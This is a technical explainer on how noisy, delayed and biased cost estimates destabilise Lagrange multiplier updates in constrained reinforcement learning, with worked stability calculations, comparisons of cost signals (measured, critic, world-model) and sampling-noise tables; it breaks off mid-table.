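# How noisy, delayed and biased cost estimates destabilise Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

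## Constrained reinforcement learning and the multiplier update

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each situation to a choice of action) to increase total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. For example, a simulated robot might earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost whenever it touches a hazard. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated control tasks, to measure progress.

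The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward and a cost for each step, and a cost limit d. Write J_R for the expected total reward of an episode under the current policy and J_C for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

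Many papers discount later rewards and costs, which changes the values but not the structure of the problem. The limit d applies to the average episode cost J_C, so with d = 25, a policy whose episodes cost 0 half the time and 50 the other half meets it exactly. Because J_C averages over every episode the policy could produce, a training loop can only estimate it.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constrained problem into one with a single objective, the Lagrangian:

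L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint, with each unit of expected cost taking λ units off the objective. The policy is chosen to maximise L and λ to minimise it, so Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, treat the two as players in a zero-sum game. The solution is a saddle point, where neither player can improve alone. They also show that if some policy stays under the limit by a margin ξ, the optimal λ is at most the reward that policy gives up, divided by ξ. For example, if the policy gives up 100 units of reward to stay 10 units under the limit, the optimal λ is at most 10.

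Training an ordinary agent on reward minus λ times cost, with λ fixed, does not in general solve the constrained problem, even when λ is optimal. A two-armed bandit (a one-step problem with two possible actions) from Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, shows why. Restated in terms of cost, the first arm has reward 1 and cost 1, the second has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.3. The best policy pulls the first arm 30% of the time. If p is the probability of pulling it, the Lagrangian is p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ, which is linear in p. The best response is always to pull the first arm when λ is below 1 and never to pull it when λ is above 1, while at λ = 1 every p does equally well. No fixed λ therefore singles out p = 0.3, so the multiplier has to keep responding to the policy, which makes training a feedback loop.

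### The actor update and the dual update

Each pass through the loop makes two changes. The actor update moves the policy's parameters, with step size η, in the direction that raises J_R − λJ_C. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, also divide this objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise produce very large policy steps. The dual update moves the multiplier:

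λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d))

Here α is the dual step size and the hat on Ĵ_C marks an estimate. With d = 25 and α = 0.01, an estimate of 35 raises λ by 0.1 and an estimate of 15 lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. Apart from that floor, λ is its starting value plus α times the sum of all past differences between estimated cost and d. Control engineers call this kind of rule integral control, and Stooke and colleagues base their analysis on the resemblance.

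The estimate can come from measured cost, the average total cost of episodes the agent ran, or from a cost critic, a learned network that predicts future cost from a state or a state-action pair. Most training loops have a cost critic anyway, because the actor update uses it to estimate which actions lead to less cost. Stooke and colleagues update λ from sampled episode cost and the policy from separate reward and cost critics. They keep the critics separate because λ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on the combined signal would go out of date with every change.

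The source of the data also matters. On-policy methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learn only from episodes of the current policy, while off-policy methods such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) need fewer new episodes because they also learn from a replay buffer, a store of transitions from earlier policies. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) built PPO and SAC versions of a multiplier method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The PPO version uses the same batch of current episodes to update the policy and the multiplier. The SAC version trains the actor and critics on replayed transitions but takes the multiplier's cost signal from recent rollout or evaluation episodes.

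### Level and ranking

Both the actor update and the dual update therefore use the cost estimate, but in different ways. The actor update uses the gradient of the estimated cost, or equivalently the differences in estimated cost between actions in the same state. The dual update compares the level of the estimated cost, a single number, with the limit d.

If a reward critic overrates every action by 50, neither the gradient nor the best action changes. Even a reward estimate that is ten times too large does limited harm. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the optimal λ by the same constant, and the dual update can find the new value, though the loop's step sizes then no longer suit it. A constant error b in the cost estimate also leaves the actor's gradient unchanged, but it shifts the point at which λ settles. The dual update stops changing λ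 only when J_C + b = d, so the true cost settles at J_C = d − b. With d = 25 and an estimate that is 5 too low, the true cost settles at 30, while the training log records a cost of 25, exactly at the limit.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a reward estimate far from the truth can still improve the policy if it preserves the order of the actions, whereas the dual update compares a cost estimate with an absolute threshold. The claim about rewards needs qualifying once λ is above zero, because the actor then weighs reward against cost and the order of the rewards alone no longer settles the choice. Suppose two actions have rewards of 10 and 8, costs of 3 and 1, and λ = 0.5. The first action wins, 8.5 to 7.5. If the critic estimates the rewards at 8.5 and 8, their order is unchanged but the second action wins, 7.5 to 7. An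 error that shifted both reward estimates by the same amount would not change the choice.

Wu and colleagues also point out that an estimate on the wrong side of the limit pushes λ the wrong way. If true cost is 24, the limit 25 and the estimate 26, λ rises when it should fall. They go further and argue that a slight error can make λ completely wrong, because the optimal λ is infinite when estimated cost exceeds the threshold and zero when it does not. Yu and colleagues state the same fact with a cap, λ_max. Hold the policy fixed, and J_R and J_C become constants. As a function of λ, the Lagrangian is then a straight line with slope d − J_C, and its minimum over the interval from 0 to λ_max lies at one end:

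- if J_C < d, the minimising λ is 0;
- if J_C = d, every λ in the interval does equally well;
- if J_C > d, the minimising λ is λ_max.

Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier at λ_max = 10 in their experiments. With that cap and d = 25, raising the cost estimate from 24.9 to 25.1 moves the exact solution for the multiplier from 0 to 10. They stress that this jump occurs even when the cost estimates are exact.

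The jump occurs in a loop that solves for λ afresh at every pass, which the usual dual update does not do. With α = 0.01, an estimate of 25.1 when the true value is 24.9 changes λ by +0.001 instead of −0.001, so a single error of that size hardly matters. But small steps don't stop errors that keep the same sign from accumulating, because the dual update adds them all up.

### Oscillation with exact costs

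Because the update adds up constraint violations over time, λ overshoots even when every cost estimate is exact. λ rises as long as cost is above the limit d, so it is at its highest when cost reaches d. The penalty is then too large, so cost keeps falling, and λ starts to decrease only after cost has dropped below d.

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out these dynamics for neural networks in the 1980s. In their method, the variables x follow the downhill gradient of f + λg, where f is the objective and g is the constraint function, while λ grows at a rate equal to g. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives a second-order equation, that of a mass on a damped spring. The constraint supplies the spring force, and the matrix of second derivatives of f + λg supplies the damping. If that matrix is positive definite, meaning that f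 + λg curves upwards in every direction, and the variables stay bounded, the system settles on the constraint. Platt and Barr also multiplied the constraint by a gain k, which doesn't change the solution. As they raised k, the system began to oscillate around the constraint, and at higher k it oscillated faster and took longer to converge. In one of their applications, decoding a noisy signal, the objective was linear, and the plain method oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty.

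The two-armed bandit has the same defect because its Lagrangian is linear in p. Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual algorithm on it for 1,000 iterations, and the policy oscillated even though rewards and costs were deterministic and there was no sampling noise. Theoretical guarantees can hide this oscillation. Lu and colleagues observe that the guarantees usually cover a policy drawn at random from all those visited during training, whereas practitioners deploy the last one. Ding and colleagues similarly criticise guarantees about averages. If the cost is 10 above the limit half the time and 10 below it the other half, the average meets the limit, but the final policy may be at either extreme.

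The same pattern appears in deep reinforcement learning, with added noise. Stooke and colleagues show a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200 whose cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training. λ trails cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is the usual sign of a badly tuned integral controller. They damp the oscillation with a PID controller, which adds terms for the current excess and its trend. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability to the same cause, that the multiplier's adjustments inherently lag behind rapid shifts in the policy's behaviour. Fresher cost data would not remove this lag, because it comes from the update rule. In practice, it has to be managed through tuning. *LOCU* (2026) describes how the dual feedback loop can dominate training, with results that depend on the initial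 λ and on the relative step sizes of the two updates.

Overshoot is a temporary rise in cost above its limit or in λ above its optimal value, whereas persistent violation means that true expected cost stays above the limit after training has settled. Yu and colleagues' measurements of PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier illustrate the difference. On a simulated ant with a cost limit of d = 25, cost exceeded the limit in 38.7% of logged updates over training, but the mean cost they report for the method on that task is 22.5, which is below the limit. The runs contain both sampling noise and oscillation, and the percentage does not separate their effects.

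### A worked example without error

A model with two variables does allow the separation. Near the optimum, let x be the policy's deviation from the optimal policy, signed so that positive x means too much cost, and let m be the multiplier's deviation from its optimal value. Assume that the optimal λ is comfortably above zero, so that the floor in the dual update plays no part. To first order the two updates are:

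x ← x − η(a·x + c·m)

m ← m + α·c·x

The coefficient a is the curvature of the Lagrangian around the optimal policy, which pulls x back towards zero. The coefficient c measures how strongly cost responds to the policy, so c·x equals J_C − d. In this example, η = 0.1, a = c = 1, and both lines use the old values of x and m.

Each step multiplies the pair (x, m) by the same 2 × 2 matrix, and the matrix's eigenvalues z decide everything. They solve:

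z² − (2 − ηa)z + (1 − ηa + ηαc²) = 0

If both eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, deviations die out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) apply this standard test for local convergence to games of this type in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*. The eigenvalues are complex once α exceeds ηa²/(4c²), here 0.025, and the deviations then oscillate.

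If the multiplier starts one unit too low and the policy has fully adapted to it, then m = −1 and x = 1, so cost is one unit over the limit.

With α = 0.01 the eigenvalues are real, about 0.989 and 0.911, and cost falls slowly towards the limit without crossing it. The excess takes about 73 steps to halve and about 275 to fall below 0.05, and the policy violates the constraint the whole time. Stooke and colleagues likewise note that when the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy, as some convergence proofs require, many violating iterations may pass before the penalty takes full effect.

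With α = 0.1 the eigenvalues are 0.95 ± 0.087i, with magnitude 0.954 and an angle that corresponds to a period of about 69 steps. Cost reaches the limit at about step 23, just as m peaks at 0.34 above the optimum. Cost therefore keeps falling to 0.2 below the limit around step 35, crosses back near step 58 and peaks at 0.04 above the limit around step 70. Each full cycle shrinks the swing to about 4% of its previous size. Cost stays within 0.05 of the limit from about step 52 on, five times sooner than with the cautious step size, which may justify a little overshoot.

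At α = 1 the eigenvalues have magnitude 1, and the loop cycles indefinitely with a period of about 20 steps. Above α = 1 the oscillations grow until they are limited by the floor at λ = 0 or by some nonlinearity that the model omits. The stability limit is α = a/c² for any η small enough to keep the policy update stable, so a smaller policy step does not allow a larger dual step. Lower curvature reduces both the stability limit and the value of α at which oscillation begins; halving a reduces them to 0.5 and about 0.006. With a = 0, as in the bandit, no positive α is stable.

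The stability limit of 1 depends on the order of the updates. Zhang and colleagues compared simultaneous updates, as used here, with alternating ones, in which the second update uses the result of the first. In games with no curvature, simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, whereas alternating ones stay bounded if the step is not too large. In the worked example, alternation raises the stability limit from 1 to 38. At α = 0.1 it has little effect, lengthening the period from 69 steps to 71. Published algorithms differ in the order they use. Stooke and colleagues alternate, updating λ from the latest episodes and then using the new value in the same pass's policy update. Yu and colleagues keep the old λ during the policy update and use the new one in the next pass.

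If the actor's cost gradient remains exact, an imperfect cost estimate changes only the second line, which becomes m ← m + α(c·x + e), where e is the estimate's error at that step. A constant e leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and only moves the resting point to x = −e/c.

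## Choosing the cost signal that drives the multiplier

The error e in the dual update depends on where the cost estimate comes from. A training loop can measure the cost of completed episodes, average a cost critic's predictions over replayed states without running new episodes, or train a world model (a learned simulator of the environment) and use the cost of the episodes it generates. Critics and world models supply an estimate at every gradient step, whereas measured cost arrives only when an episode ends. But the errors of critics and world models tend to keep the same sign from one update to the next, so they accumulate in λ.

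### What the dual update enforces

A short calculation shows how errors in the signal reach the true cost. Write Ĵ_k for the cost signal at the k-th dual update and J_k for the true expected cost of the policy at that point. Because max(0, u) is never smaller than u,

λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + α(Ĵ_k − d)

and therefore Ĵ_k − d ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/α. Summing this over K updates cancels every intermediate value of λ and leaves

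average of Ĵ_k ≤ d + (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK)

For example, if α = 0.01 and λ rises from 0 to 2 over 1,000 updates, the signal averaged at most 0.2 above the limit. The bound holds for any sequence of signals and any way of training the policy. If λ never touches zero, the two sides are equal. If λ stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero as K grows, so the long-run average of the signal cannot exceed d.

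The bound says nothing yet about the true cost. Split the signal into the true cost, a bias b_k and zero-mean noise n_k, so that Ĵ_k = J_k + b_k + n_k. Then:

average of J_k ≤ d − average of b_k − average of n_k + (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK)

If the noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, its average over K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. For single-episode costs with a standard deviation of 20, the average error is about 0.6 after 1,000 updates. The noise still makes λ fluctuate during training, and the effect of these fluctuations depends on batch size and step size. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if the signal is 5 too low and d = 25, the true cost can still settle at 30. This bias is hard to notice from λ, which settles as smoothly as it would with an unbiased signal.

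The bound fails if the loop also caps λ from above, because clipping can make the new λ smaller than λ_k + α(Ĵ_k − d). With a cap of 10, λ can stay at 10 indefinitely while cost remains above the limit. The bound is also weak when αK is small, because even a modest rise in λ then allows a large average excess.

Finally, the summed-update bound concerns a signed average, in which low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, define constraint violation in the same signed way. They shift costs so that the limit is zero, add up the costs of all steps and count only a positive total. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove the bound for their method, CA-MAMBA, which trains teams of agents mostly inside a world model. One of their experiments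 shows how much a signed average can hide. Two agents jointly control a simulated ant that incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, and the cost limit is d = 25 per episode. Total cost over the first million steps was about 23,000, or about 23 per 1,000-step episode, which is below the cost limit. Yet individual episodes exceeded that limit by a total of about 14,500. Cost was zero for the first 400,000 steps, which offset a later stretch in which average episode cost reached 83.

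### Measured cost of fresh episodes

λ is usually updated from measured cost. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) compares the August 2026 versions of three reference codebases: OpenAI's safety-starter-agents, and OmniSafe and Safe-Policy-Optimization (SafePO) from the PKU-Alignment group. In all three, the actor learns from a cost critic, while λ is updated from raw measured cost. An episode's total cost does not identify which actions the actor should avoid, but the dual update needs only a number to compare with d.

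Measured cost has the right units for that comparison because it is the undiscounted total over a whole episode, which is the quantity that d limits. It is also unbiased if the current policy ran the episodes and the loop counts all of them. But an episode of 1,000 steps yields only one measurement, and an off-policy learner that makes one gradient update per step changes its critics 1,000 times while that episode runs.

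Off-policy methods can also update λ from measured cost. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, train the actor and critics of their method, RAFALE, from a replay buffer of a million transitions. They update λ every 2,000 steps using the mean cost of the ten most recently completed episodes, so critic error does not enter the dual signal. With 1,000-step episodes, about two of the ten are new at each update and the rest come from slightly older policies, which adds some delay. RAFALE's mean final cost was within the limit on all seven tasks tested, while the method of Wu and colleagues, whose dual update relies on critic predictions, met the limit on three. The two methods also differ in their actors and objectives, so this comparison is at most weak evidence about which cost signal works better.

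Parallel data collection can bias even measured cost. If several workers run episodes at once and the learner uses each episode as soon as it finishes, short episodes arrive first. When short episodes tend to have high cost, as when a team loses all its units early in a battle, the episodes received so far include too many high-cost ones.

Shmueli and Shperberg show that this bias stays small in total. With W workers and episode costs between 0 and C_max, the expected errors over any number of updates sum to at most 2(W − 1)C_max, where each error is the difference between an episode's cost and the expected cost of the policy that ran it. The sum is bounded because every episode is eventually counted, so only episodes still running when the span of updates begins or ends can distort it, and there are at most W − 1 of them at each end. With four workers and a maximum cost of 8, the total is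 at most 48, or an average of 0.048 per update over 1,000 updates.

That argument does not apply to a loop that discards unfinished episodes. Suppose half of all episodes succeed within 10 steps at no cost, while the other half last 100 steps and cost 8. If the loop restarts every worker after 50 steps and counts only completed episodes, the measured cost is 0, but the true expected cost is 4. This bias recurs in every batch, so it shifts the enforced limit just as a biased critic would.

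### Critic predictions over replayed states

A cost critic lets the training loop update λ without waiting for episodes to finish. At each gradient step, the loop can draw a batch of states from the replay buffer, let the current policy choose an action in each, and average the predicted costs. Averaging over hundreds of states also reduces the noise from individual episodes. But any bias in the critic also biases λ, and many of the states were collected by older policies.

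Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, tried setting λ from the cost critic's mean prediction over replayed states, as earlier work with fully observed states had done, but abandoned the approach. Their method, Safe SLAC, controls Safety Gym robots from camera images. A learned model condenses past images and actions into a latent state, a short vector of numbers that the reward and cost critics take as input. The cost critic's predictions were so biased that the agent could not learn a safe policy, and the standard corrections for critic bias that they tried did not solve the problem. They attribute the bias to the camera's limited view, the off-policy data, and training targets that rely on the critic's own next prediction.

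They therefore set λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode and kept the critic for training the actor. With d = 25 and three runs per task, this version ended with a safe policy on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a four-legged robot's cost stayed slightly above the limit. Raising λ's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ reduced the robot's cost, but also its reward. The paper's appendix lists a default of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the code is worth checking before reproducing the method. Hogewind and colleagues give no curves or figures for the abandoned version, so their account shows that critic bias can make the method fail, but not how large the bias was.

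Using the critic to update λ still has an advantage, because the actor and λ then share one cost estimate. Baelde shows that a mismatch between their estimates can make the loop oscillate in environments that change periodically, such as advertising auctions with a daily cycle. The drawback is that critic bias shifts the enforced limit. Baelde considers this the lesser problem because one can measure the bias against real cost and adjust the target. If the critic underestimates cost by 5, setting the target to 20 makes the true cost settle at 25.

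This is a reasonable trade when the bias is steady and the environment cycles. But the correction requires measured cost, and if the bias drifts as the policy changes, someone has to keep adjusting the target. Measured cost then drives the multiplier again, only more slowly. For a stationary task, it seems simpler to update λ directly from measured cost.

### Discounted critics and undiscounted limits

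Even a perfect critic can supply the wrong signal for updating λ, because critics usually discount future costs. They multiply a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, while the limit d applies to the undiscounted sum over an episode. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to at most 100, so the critic in effect counts only about 100 steps. If an episode of 1,000 steps costs 25, spread evenly, each step costs 0.025 and the critic predicts about 2.5. Comparing that prediction with d = 25 drives λ to zero, and the true episode cost could rise to 250 before the prediction reached 25.

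The usual repair converts the limit into the critic's units. For episodes of H steps, Li and colleagues use:

h = d · (1 − γ^H) / ((1 − γ)H)

With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, the factor is almost exactly 0.1, so a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. With γ = 0.995, the limit becomes about 5. Li and colleagues describe the formula as a way to calibrate scale, not as an unbiased estimate, because it assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode.

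The assumption matters a lot. The table gives a perfect critic's predictions at γ = 0.99 for three policies whose episodes all last 1,000 steps and cost exactly 25. The critic counts no cost after the episode ends.

| When the cost occurs | Prediction at the first state | Average over all states visited |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly throughout | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| One unit per step in the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
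| One unit per step in the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

All three policies exactly meet the true limit. With the limit converted to 2.5, a signal taken from first states would put the early-cost policy at almost nine times the limit and the late-cost policy near zero. Averaging over all visited states captures late costs well but misses most of the early ones, since few states precede them. A policy can also change the timing of its costs as it learns, so a conversion factor that was right early in training may be wrong later.

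Averaging a critic's predictions over replayed states underestimates the episode's cost even without discounting, because an undiscounted critic predicts only the cost that remains from each state. If costs are spread evenly, the average visited state is halfway through the episode, so the average prediction is about 12.5 when the episode costs 25. The signal has to come from predictions at first states, or the limit has to be halved to match.

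The conversion does little harm when measured cost drives the multiplier. RAFALE multiplies the difference between measured cost and d by the same factor of 0.1 before updating λ. This makes the dual step ten times smaller, but λ still stops changing when measured cost equals d. The converted limit also appears in RAFALE's actor objective, where it helps set the predicted cost above which an action is penalised. An inaccurate conversion can therefore make the actor too cautious or too bold, but it doesn't change the limit that λ enforces.

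### Cost imagined by a world model

World models reduce the amount of real interaction needed for training. Once the model is reasonably accurate, the agent can train its policy on predicted rewards and costs from short imagined episodes that start from stored states. CA-MAMBA, published by Shmueli and Shperberg in October 2026, combines two earlier methods of this kind. MAMBA is a world model for teams of agents, but it doesn't predict cost. SafeDreamer, a single-agent method, predicts cost and, when it trains its policy in imagination, also sets λ from the imagined cost. CA-MAMBA adds cost prediction to MAMBA and trains the policy on imagined rollouts of 14 steps, but it sets λ from the measured cost of each real episode.

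On battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where cost counts lost units, CA-MAMBA had lower cost than both model-free baselines on 23 of 24 combinations of battle and limit after 100,000 interactions. The stronger baseline, a multi-agent version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, typically needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to match CA-MAMBA in both cost and win rate. These gains do not depend on updating λ with imagined cost, because the loop has to run real episodes anyway to train the world model, and each one supplies a measured cost.

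#### Where imagined cost goes wrong

Shmueli and Shperberg derive an exact expression for the gap between real and imagined cost. Let J be a policy's expected discounted cost over H real steps, and Ĵ its expected discounted cost over H imagined steps from the same starting states. Then:

J − Ĵ = Σ γ^t (B_c(t) + γ B_V(t)), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

B_c(t) is the average amount by which the real cost of step t exceeds the model's prediction for the same state and action. B_V(t) measures errors in predicting the next state. It is the average amount by which the model's predicted remaining cost from the real next state exceeds its predicted remaining cost from the next state it would have generated. Both averages are over states that the real system visits.

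The formula comes from considering an episode that runs on the real system for t steps and then finishes in the model. The episode is entirely simulated at t = 0 and entirely real at t = H. Moving the switch one step later, from t to t + 1, replaces one predicted cost and one generated state with real ones, which changes the expected total cost by exactly γ^t(B_c(t) + γB_V(t)). Adding up these changes gives the gap between the simulated and real totals.

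The split separates two kinds of error. A driving model might assign the correct cost to a crash but almost never generate one. Its B_c would then be close to zero and its B_V positive, and the imagined cost would be too low. Errors with opposite signs can also cancel, so an inaccurate model may still produce the correct total cost.

Keeping imagined cost far enough below the limit to cover the worst possible gap may require a safety margin too large to be useful. For 14 steps and γ = 0.99, Shmueli and Shperberg calculate a margin of 13.1ε_c + 83.2c_maxε_P, where ε_c bounds the average error in predicted cost, c_max is the largest cost of a step, and ε_P bounds the average error in the predicted distribution of next states on a scale from 0 to 1. No model could be wrong by more than 13.1c_max over these 14 steps, so the margin is useless once ε_P exceeds 0.16. The best upper estimates of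 ε_P they could obtain from training data, for each agent separately, were between 0.45 and 0.77. The true errors may be smaller, but the data are not enough to establish a useful margin.

The model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. In the most closely studied battle, eight soldiers against eight, it predicted an average cost of 0.73 over 14 steps, whereas the actual average was 1.08, a shortfall of 33%. Its predictions for the cost of individual steps were off by less than 1%, but it consistently underestimated the cost that would follow from the next state, much like the driving model that never generates a crash.

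On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, imagined cost fell short of real cost by 35% on average, but by 68%, 23% and 4% in the three individual runs. The one-step errors measured on this task explain little of that shortfall. If a shortfall of one third carried over to whole episodes, a multiplier that held imagined cost at 25 would let real cost settle at 37.5. Because the shortfall varied so much between runs, no fixed correction factor would have worked.

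#### Measured against imagined cost

Shmueli and Shperberg also ran CA-MAMBA with λ set from imagined cost. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final real cost over three runs.

| Task and limit | λ from measured cost | λ from imagined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-against-eight battle, d = 0 | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 2.49 ± 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah, d = 5 | 18.2 ± 15.9 | 29.1 ± 48.0 |
| HalfCheetah, d = 25 | 16.6 ± 2.0 | 87.0 ± 75.0 |

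The clearest difference is on HalfCheetah at d = 25, where runs using measured cost met the limit and runs using imagined cost exceeded it more than threefold. The two sets of runs are a few months apart, but repeating the measured-cost version on the newer code gave a cost of 10.2 ± 4.4, also within the limit. Model error may not explain all of the excess. The imagined signal is a discounted sum, so part of the excess is a unit error unless the limit is converted as well.

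The other two rows are less informative. At d = 5, both versions missed the limit on average, though two of three runs met it with the imagined signal and one of three with the measured signal. In the battle, the two costs differ by 0.44, about one standard deviation. Because d = 0 and soldiers die in nearly every battle, λ cannot settle, and a lower signal can only slow its rise. It reached 0.22 with imagined cost and 0.54 with measured cost.

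Updating the multiplier from measured cost did not guarantee that CA-MAMBA met its limits. After 100,000 interactions it met 5 of 12 non-zero casualty limits and none of the zero-casualty limits. At least part of the problem was that the multiplier changed slowly. CA-MAMBA applies a step size of 10⁻⁵ four times per episode, so α is effectively 4 × 10⁻⁵. A HalfCheetah run has about K = 1,000 episodes, which makes αK only 0.04. In the runs at d = 25, the multiplier λ ended near 0.44, so the summed-update bound allows measured cost to average 0.44/0.04 = 11 above the limit over the whole run.

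Further runs on HalfCheetah at d = 5 support this explanation. Fixing λ at 1 kept all six runs within the limit, with about the same reward as the learned multiplier. A step size ten times larger also met the limit, but with 25% less reward.

The success of a fixed λ also shows that the model's cost predictions were good enough to train the actor, even though they were too low for the dual update. In the eight-against-eight battle, fixing λ at 1 instead of 0 cut cost from 5.28 to 1.75 and raised the win rate from 63% to 97%. CA-MAMBA rescales the estimated cost advantages of actions to a standard spread before each actor update, so multiplying all predicted costs by the same positive factor does not change the update once the critic has adapted. Errors that differ from state to state can still distort the actor's update, and using measured cost in the dual update will not correct them.

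Shmueli and Shperberg give an extreme example with two actions and d = 0. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the model predicts zero cost for both. The actor prefers the unsafe action at any λ, because λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero. The measured cost is always 1, so λ rises by α at every update without limit. The summed-update bound still holds with equality, because λ grows by αK over K updates, which permits an average excess of exactly 1. In a training log, this failure would appear as a steadily rising λ and a cost that does not fall.

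## Sampling noise: batch size, step size and variance reduction

Updating λ from measured costs avoids the critic's bias but adds noise from individual episodes. If episode costs have standard deviation σ, their average over N independent episodes has a standard error of σ/√N. The dual update multiplies that error by α, so each update adds noise with variance α²σ²/N to λ.

Sparse costs make σ large. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, an expanded successor to Safety Gym, charge a robot for entering a hazard or touching an obstacle, so one episode may cost nothing and the next a great deal. Suppose d = 25, the true cost is 27 and σ = 40, which is roughly the case if 31% of episodes cost 86 and the rest cost nothing. The multiplier should rise, but with small batches it often falls:

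| Episodes per update, N | Standard error | Chance that λ moves the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 41% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 2% |

These chances assume that the averages are normally distributed. For the two-outcome distribution, the exact chances are 37% at N = 20 and 15% at N = 400.

A single update at N = 20 therefore carries little information, but λ sums the updates. Over 80 updates, the true excess raises λ by 160α, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 80α. A single update with 1,600 episodes has the same two-to-one ratio of excess to noise. Either way, distinguishing a cost of 27 from a limit of 25 takes about 1,600 episodes, or 1.6 million steps if each episode lasts 1,000.

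Telling whether the cost J_C is above or below its limit d gets harder as training brings the two closer together. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the relative variance of a constraint estimate diverges at the constraint boundary for any estimator, because the excess shrinks to zero and the noise does not. Once J_C equals d, each multiplier update is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

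Strict limits on rare events have the same problem. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained SAC agents to navigate video-game maps with limits on how often certain events may occur. On the larger map, the agent may stand in lava on at most 0.1% of steps, and each multiplier update uses the latest 5,000 steps. A policy at that limit averages five lava steps per batch. If steps were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be about √5, or 45% of the mean. An agent that walks into lava probably stays there for several steps, which makes the count vary more.

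### The floor at zero turns noise into a penalty

When a policy is safely below the limit, the correct λ is zero. Noise can push λ up from there but not down. Take a fixed policy whose cost lies a margin δ below the limit, and let u be the amount that the floor adds back whenever an update would have made λ negative:

λ_new − u = λ + α(Ĵ_C − d)

At every update either λ_new or u is zero, so the square of the left side is λ_new² + u². Once the distribution of λ has settled, its mean and mean square stop changing. Averaging the equation then gives an average u of αδ, and averaging its square gives:

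average λ = [α²(σ²/N + δ²) − average u²] / (2αδ) ≤ ασ²/(2δN)

The inequality holds because the average of u² is at least (αδ)². With α = 0.035, δ = 2, σ = 40 and N = 20, the bound is 0.7, while λ averages about 0.53 if the estimates are normally distributed. The bound is a fair estimate of the average λ when the standard error is much larger than δ. Raising N to 400 lowers the bound to 0.035.

So a policy that already meets the constraint still trains against a penalty of about half a unit of reward per unit of cost. The penalty pushes cost further below the limit, which reduces reward but not safety. The same averaging works while the policy is learning. If training settles, the average true cost is d minus the average of u/α.

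A cap on λ can let cost exceed the limit if it is too low, so theoretical algorithms set it above the optimal λ. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap at 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays under the limit by ξ. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 10, the cap is 20, twice the largest possible value of the optimal λ.

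### Noise in the closed loop

A policy that responds to λ limits how far noise can carry it. If λ drifts too high, the policy reduces its cost and λ comes back down. In the two-variable model of the loop, with policy step size η, curvature a and cost sensitivity c, adding zero-mean noise of variance v = σ²/N to the cost signal gives, for small η and for α well below the stability limit a/c²:

- variance of the true cost ≈ αc²v/(2a)
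- variance of λ ≈ (αv/2)(a/c² + α/(ηa))

Slowing the policy down doesn't make the true cost steadier. A slower policy follows less of each swing in λ, but it also corrects λ later, so the swings grow.

The table uses a = c = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 40, and assumes that λ stays above its floor. Settling means bringing cost within 0.05 of the limit, and the number of updates this takes comes from the earlier example without noise.

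| α | N | Standard deviation of true cost | Standard deviation of λ | Updates to settle | Episodes to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 52 | 1,040 |
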